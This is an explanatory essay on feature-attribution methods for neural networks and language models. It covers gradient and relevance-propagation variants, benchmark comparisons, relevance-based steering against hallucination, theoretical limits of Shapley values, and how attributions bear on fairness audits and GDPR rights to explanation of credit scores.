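The difference matters most where the network divides a list of activations by a measure of its overall size, as language models do repeatedly. A simplified version with two components is L = a / √(a² + b²). With a = 3 and b = 4, L is 3/5 = 0.6, so patching a to 0 lowers L by 0.6. The gradient with respect to a is 0.128, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 3 × 0.128 = 0.384. RelP treats the divisor as a constant 5, so ρ = 1/5 and it predicts a fall of 0.6.

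The same shortcut can also fail. Patching b to 0 shrinks the divisor, which raises L from 0.6 to 1. The gradient version predicts a rise of 0.384, close to the actual 0.4, while RelP predicts no change. RelP is therefore not a better approximation in general. Only experiments can show which error matters more in real models.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both versions in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one above. They measured the correlation with activation patching separately for attention outputs, the outputs of the feed-forward layers between attention steps, and the residual stream, which carries the running total from layer to layer. The table covers five of the models. Each cell lists the gradient version first and RelP second.

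| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where the plain gradient was already very accurate. Agreement was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is a concern because researchers need approximations most for large models.

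The same researchers also looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. They mostly scored features instead of neurons. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable pieces. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. With RelP, the researchers found sets of features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path.

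These results support LRP as a source of practical corrections more than they support deep Taylor decomposition. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0, which matches the gradient, in the ordinary linear layers and used no special rule for attention. The improvement came from how RelP treats rescaling, activation functions and, in some models, gates.

### Do the newer methods beat simple rankings?

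*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a second prompt. LTP starts with the direction in the model's final layer that raises the target word's score. It passes this direction backwards through the network, using the AttnLRP approximation for softmax. It scores each component by how closely the component's activation matches the direction that reaches it.

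Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with exact activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. On long reading-comprehension prompts, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

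But simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations beat LTP on one task. Each method was scored by removing or keeping its top-ranked components, with a higher score being better. On factual statements, LTP scored 123.5 and the simple ranking 92.8, but on the task with the two names, the simple ranking scored 92.9 and LTP 86.9. LTP found a small, effective set of components sooner on that task, raising the probability of the right name above 140% of its original value, but the probability then fell as components that counted against it were added back. A simple method also came close to LTP at ranking input words. On reading comprehension, the average attention weight scored 72.4 and LTP 74.8, though LTP was far ahead on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

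*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on 12 combinations of task and model from a public benchmark. The test keeps the top-ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks, replaces the values of all the others with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the preference for the right answer remains. The main score averages this over sets of different sizes. Large sets dominate that score, so the paper adds a second one, compactness, which gives small sets more weight and counts only whether the right answer is still preferred.

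| Ranking method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Learned ranking | 2.06 | 0.48 |

RelP beat gradient times input on average, but on the task with the two names in GPT-2 small its main score was 0.25, about what a random order gets. On the same model and kind of task, RelP's correlation with activation patching had been at least 0.96 for every kind of component. One possible reason is that those correlations compared components of the same kind, whereas the benchmark ranks attention heads and feed-forward blocks together. Arora and colleagues found that weak and strong methods disagreed mainly about the feed-forward blocks, and misplacing a single important one could make the whole set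 fail. Differences in the prompts or implementation could also have contributed.

Exact patching didn't rank first either, although RelP and LTP both use it as their standard. It measures one component at a time, so it can miss components that substitute for each other. Integrated gradients, which uses no propagation rules, scored about the same as AttnLRP on the main metric and better on compactness, but it needed ten times as many backward passes.

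The last row is Arora and colleagues' own method. It keeps a random number of components at each training step and adjusts the scores so that the model's behaviour is preserved. This training goal is close to what the benchmark measures, so a high score is less surprising, as with Zhou and Shah's direct search for explanations. A main score above 1 also means that the output favours the right answer more strongly with only the selected parts than with the whole model. That is useful for finding parts that promote the answer, but it is an odd kind of faithfulness. The method's lead over integrated gradients nearly disappears on compactness.

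*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) builds graphs of how relevance passes from layer to layer when language models fail on realistic benchmarks. These graphs show how components are connected, which scores for single components don't.

### Steering a model while it runs

Models that read both images and text sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. One suspected cause is that they rely too much on the text and on habits of language. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used relevance to push the model back towards the image. They call their method LIME, but it is unrelated to the older explanation method of that name. For each word the model generates, it works as follows:

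1. Compute the relevance of every image token and text token with AttnLRP.
2. Make small changes to the attention layers' keys and values that shift relevance towards the image tokens.
3. Repeat the first two steps several times, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much.
4. Generate the word, then discard the changes.

The quantity to minimise is

−(1/|P|) Σᵢ log sᵢ + λ × KL,

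where P is the set of image tokens and sᵢ is token i's share of the relevance after a softmax over all the input tokens. KL measures how far the predictions have moved, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The model's weights never change, in contrast to a 2026 method by Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein that uses LRP during fine-tuning to reduce reliance on spurious cues.

On questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", the method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best rival that also needed no training reached 87.0%. Gains were smaller for stronger models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rose from 85.3% to 86.4%. In LLaVA's longer image descriptions, the share with at least one invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%. But the share of real objects that the descriptions included also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of the improvement may have come from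 describing less. On Qwen-VL-Chat, a rival method did slightly better, with invented objects in 44.2% of descriptions against 44.5%.

Allouche and Keshet also tested whether the direction of the shift mattered. They used questions about objects that were present, and varied which tokens gained or lost relevance.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More relevance on random tokens | 83.4% |
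| More relevance on the image | 90.4% |
| Less relevance on the image | 82.7% |
| More relevance on the object in question | 92.1% |
| Less relevance on the object in question | 79.8% |

This is good evidence that the scores identify tokens that matter, because an equally large push towards random tokens did almost nothing. However, the right answer to all these questions was "yes", so a change that merely made the model answer "yes" more often would also look like an improvement. That is unlikely to fully explain the improvement, because the main results include questions about absent objects and accuracy rose there too.

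The experiment doesn't show that AttnLRP's scores are correct shares of the prediction, because the method needs only a signal that moves the model in a helpful direction, and a rough one might be enough. Allouche and Keshet varied the tokens, the layers, the number of steps and the strength of the penalty, but used AttnLRP throughout. Running the same procedure with gradient times input would show how much of the benefit depends on the propagation rules.

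The extra computing time also matters when comparing this method with simpler ones. On the easiest set of questions, seven rounds of adjustment per word raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.5% to 90.3% but made the model 9.4 times slower. MemVR, which changes hidden activations without computing relevance, reached 88.5%, about three-quarters of that gain, and made the model only 4% slower. Results for audio were also mixed. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about audio clips rose from 56.2% to 63.4%, compared with 59.5% for a simpler method, but in an older model, SALMONN, the simpler method did slightly better on the same kind of question.

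## Which conclusions can an attribution support?

A program can use attribution scores to prune or steer a model as long as they work for that purpose, but most of the conclusions people draw from the scores need other evidence to support them.

### "These scores add up to the output"

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill et al., 2025) describes a credit model whose average score is 650. The model gives an applicant called Alice a score of 720, and SHAP divides the 70-point difference among her features. High income adds 30 points, low debt adds 20, a record without late payments adds 25 and a long credit history adds 10. A recently opened account subtracts 10, and heavy use of her credit limit subtracts 5. Exact Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average by construction, whatever the model and the data.

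We can infer little about the individual scores from their sum, because moving 15 points from income to payment history would leave it unchanged. The sum also depends on the baseline. If the lender compared Alice only with approved applicants, whose average might be 700, there would be 20 points to divide instead of 70.

### "The output would change if this feature changed"

Bauer and colleagues warn that Alice can't conclude from the 30 points for income that earning more would raise her score further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how badly such inferences can fail.

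Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties. The first is conservation, which here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The second is a form of linearity. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

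A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the feature is 1 for the person concerned and 0 in the baseline. Conservation then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Here are four models, each made of straight lines between the points listed:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Output rises |
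| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Output rises |
| D | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −2 | Output rises |

Models A and B have the same score, but increasing the feature raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. Models A, C and D are identical between 0.8 and 1.2, yet their scores are 1, 0 and −2. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether changing the feature will move the output, or in which direction.

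The general proof is similar and needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about, so that models can differ there without behaving differently within that range. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour and that number as its score.

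Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that guesses from the score whether the output rises or falls. Its probability of being right about the least favourable rising model and its probability of being right about the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that the scores mislead people half the time. In a linear model, for example, they never do. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the score and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time, provided the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1.

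That condition doesn't seem to be sufficient. With n = 2 and a baseline that is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, the signs differ for about 31% of the models. With a fixed baseline of 0.9, which also meets the condition, they differ for less than 1%. So how often the scores are misleading depends heavily on the baseline.

The experiments used ordinary neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The researchers varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and asked whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. Answers based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, no method did much better than chance, but the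 features were single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

Shapley values measure contribution relative to a baseline, not sensitivity to small changes, but people still use them to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

The way out is to state the question precisely and then put it to the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can try n random values of it and see whether the output moves by more than a set amount. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. It detects a change of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

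1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries find the effect about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together, and the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. Someone also has to know or assume L. Attributions can still help decide what to query first, as the heatmaps of the horse classifier did.

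### "This feature is associated with the outcome"

Scientists often train a model to predict a disease because they want to learn about the disease. They then interpret the attribution scores as facts about the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have argued in several papers that this interpretation can be wrong even for a perfect linear model.

In a simplified version of their example, y is the quantity to predict and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. The two measurements are x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. The first could be a microphone that picks up a voice along with traffic noise, and the second a microphone that picks up only the traffic. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers y exactly. If y = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and with a baseline of zero the scores are 3 and −2. The second feature gets a large score although it is unrelated to y. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods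 in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses features of this kind, which statisticians call suppressors.

The score does correctly show that the model relies on x₂, since setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3. An engineer who deleted x₂ for being uncorrelated with y would make the predictions worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) accepts that suppressors can improve a model, but argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. That requirement seems too strict for debugging a model, but it seems right for somebody looking for signs of a disease, because a large score for x₂ could lead them to study traffic noise.

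*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists many methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. Gradients, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition do so because in a linear model they reduce to the weights, and the weight of x₂ is −1. Conditional Shapley values also give the suppressor a nonzero score. Suppose y and d are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The expected output is 1.5 given only x₁ = 3, and 0 given only x₂ = 2. The scores are then 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂, so the suppressor's score is smaller.

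Checking each feature's association with the outcome separately would exclude suppressors, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that it would also miss features that matter only together. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. The two coins together determine the outcome, although neither is associated with it on its own.

*cc-Shapley* also explains where a suppressor's score comes from. In the microphone example, y and d both affect x₁, which makes x₁ a collider. Someone who knows that x₁ is 3 can work out that y is 1 after learning that d is 2, but can't infer anything about y from d alone. The data alone don't show whether a joint association arises this way or reflects a real influence on the outcome, so the paper argues that measuring importance for several features at once requires causal knowledge.

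A conclusion about the data should also not depend on which of several equally good models was trained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two features carry the same information, and one accurate model relies on the first while another relies on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different feature on top for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking can't avoid the conflict by leaving the two features tied. The proof is four lines long and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. A list of "the top three reasons" has no room for a tie, but reporting one is probably the most honest option.

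### "This feature causes the outcome"

Some versions of Shapley values take a causal graph as an extra input, with an arrow from each feature to the features it affects. Suppose x₁ is a person's education and x₂ is their income, with x₂ = x₁ + u, where u stands for everything else that affects income. x₁ and u are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is f = x₁ + x₂, and the person whose prediction we want to explain has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the output is 4.

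| Method | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 2 | 2 |

The interventional choice ignores the link between the features, so education gets no credit for raising income. The conditional choice uses the link in both directions. It gives education that credit, but it also gives income some credit for education, because a high income suggests a good education even though it didn't cause it.

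Causal Shapley values avoid this by setting the known features through intervention and letting their effects pass only along the arrows. Setting education to 1 raises expected income to 1, for an expected output of 2. Setting income to 3 leaves education at its average, for an expected output of 3. Asymmetric Shapley values use only orders that add causes before their effects, so education always comes first and gets the full 2 points.

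Always going first can also give a feature too little credit. If the model multiplies the two features instead of adding them, the average output is 1, and the output for this person is 3. Setting education to 1 leaves the expected output at 1, so education scores 0 and income scores 2, although income's effect on the output depends on education. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* and propose DAG-SHAP, which scores the arrows instead of the features. Education has one arrow to the output and another to income. The direct arrow can be added after income's arrow, so education can get some of the credit for their joint effect.

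Sun and colleagues report that only DAG-SHAP satisfies four axioms they consider central. One of these requires a feature's score to reflect only its own influence, not influence it passes on from its causes. As with Shapley's original proof, this result supports the method only to the extent that the axioms are convincing.

All these methods need a user-supplied causal graph, and the scores can't show whether the graph is right. The methods also explain the model's output, not the outcome in the world. In the example, they divide up the effect of education on a predicted credit score, but they don't show whether education makes people more likely to repay a loan. Sun and colleagues state that they don't aim to estimate causal effects in a population.

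In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) instead try to recover the causal graph from the scores. They train a transformer to predict the next values of several time series from their past values. They then compute the LRP relevance of each past value for each prediction, average the absolute scores over many examples, and treat the past values with the largest averages as causes. In simulations, this method recovered the true graphs at least as well as established methods.

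Their theorem explains when this can work. A past value is a direct cause exactly when the probability distribution of the next value is sensitive to it, if four conditions hold:

- Hidden variables don't create false links between a series and values that don't affect it.
- Causes always come before their effects, with no effects within a single time step.
- The model's input reaches back far enough to include every cause.
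- No effects cancel each other exactly.

Time order largely rules out reverse causation here, because the future can't cause the past. The microphone example fails the second condition, since the voice and the recording occur together and the voice causes the recording.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't model hidden variables or instantaneous effects. The theorem is also about the true probability distribution, while the method uses a trained network and LRP scores that only approximate its sensitivities. Their main selection rule keeps a fixed number of causes for each series, so it selects causes even for a series that has none. The result supports reading relevance scores causally for well-measured time series, but not for a heatmap or a table of loan applicants.

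### "The model is fair" or "the model is safe"

A low score for sex or ethnicity is weak evidence of fairness, because other features can carry the same information. In Frye and colleagues' income model, sex had an average interventional score of zero, but the model still made almost the same predictions as before. Removing the protected attribute from the data is weak evidence for the same reason.

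*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses attributions in a more promising way. It computes Shapley values for the model's decisions and trains a second classifier to guess each person's group from them. If the classifier guesses better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal. Suppose a model adds up points for savings and income. Everyone in one group has 1 point for savings and 0 for income, and everyone in the other has the reverse. Everyone scores 1, but the attributions are (1, 0) for one group and (0, 1) for the other, so the classifier can always identify the group.

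Ferrara counts such a difference as unequal treatment. That seems premature, since savings and a steady income may both be legitimate reasons to lend, and the groups in this example differ in which of the two they have. The test is good at finding differences worth investigating, but deciding whether a difference is unjust requires a view on which features a lender may use.

Developers can also manipulate explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create by altering features. The explanations therefore attributed the decisions to harmless features. The attack works because the interventional choice relies on unrealistic inputs.

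A lender can do something similar without changing the model. Bauer and colleagues warn that a company could choose background data that makes a sensitive feature look less influential. Suppose a model subtracts 20 points from every woman's score. If half of the people in the background data are women, a woman's SHAP value for sex is −10. If all of them are women, it is 0. The baseline and SHAP values still add up to the model's score, because the baseline is 10 points lower in the second case. An auditor therefore needs to choose the background data, or at least see it.

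Even faithful explanations cover only the decisions that were explained. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and never sees the model rely on a forbidden cue, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a bank with a million customers, that would be 10,000 people. The estimate also doesn't apply to inputs unlike those in the sample, which matter most for safety because a rare input might trigger a dangerous output.

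*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that can prove a property for every input in a given range. For example, one might prove that changing only the applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. The optimization problems behind these proofs are hard to solve for large models, although solvers have improved enormously since the early 2000s. A proof also covers only the property somebody specified, so this one would not rule out discrimination through proxies for sex.

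### "This person has received a meaningful explanation"

For automated decisions, this is partly a legal question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people can demand under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It had also told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

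An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of comparable scores for other people. The CJEU instead required the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how, so that she can contest the result. Disclosing a complex formula or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this standard. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

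A list like Alice's is short and shows which data counted, so it partly meets the requirement. But it doesn't show what would have changed the result, and by the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, nobody can reliably work that out from the scores. Without the baseline, Alice can't tell what the points measure. The list also explains only the credit score, not the refusal, which depended on the phone operator's threshold. A list of scores alone would therefore probably not be enough, though the CJEU left such judgements to national courts.

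The CJEU's suggestion is close to the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues proposed, which is to change the input and run the model again. In another example from Bauer and colleagues, an applicant, Bob, has a score of 640 and needs more than 700. He could pass 700 by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, by using 30% of his credit limit instead of 85%, or by having both fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. These statements are true of the model because somebody has run it on each altered application, and they are much easier to act on than "credit use: −5".

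However, there are usually many such alternatives, and the company chooses which ones to show. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, warn that it could pick those that make its decisions look best. Bob might be told that a higher income would have been enough, but not that a different postcode would have been too. Customers can't check this without access to the model, so Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body to produce the explanations.

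German courts have since reached different results. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a company to state, for each item of a customer's data, what her score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, 2025). This amounts to a legal demand for occlusion scores, which have a known weakness. If either of two items is enough to lower her score, removing just one might not change it, so both could appear to have no effect. In the same month, a Munich court dismissed a similar claim, holding that there had been no automated decision of the kind the GDPR covers and that the company could invoke trade secrecy (LG München II, 2025). The CJEU had ruled in February that trade secrets don't justify a general refusal and that a court or authority must weigh the interests in each case.

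Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, objects that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". This seems slightly unfair to the judgment, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". But the practical worry is sound, because a customer who can't see the formula can't notice an inaccurate explanation.

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that consumers need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. People expect a judge to explain a decision with facts, rules and an argument that connects them, rather than a description of which neurons fired, and Górski thinks that a bank owes its customers the same kind of explanation. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive partly supports this view, because it requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated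 processing as well as its logic.

A bank could justify a score with a reasonable argument that has nothing to do with how its model computed that score. Someone could likewise have justified the horse classifier's predictions by citing manes and hooves. The stated reasons are useful to the customer only if the model's output depends on them, which the bank can check by changing the data behind each reason and running the model again.
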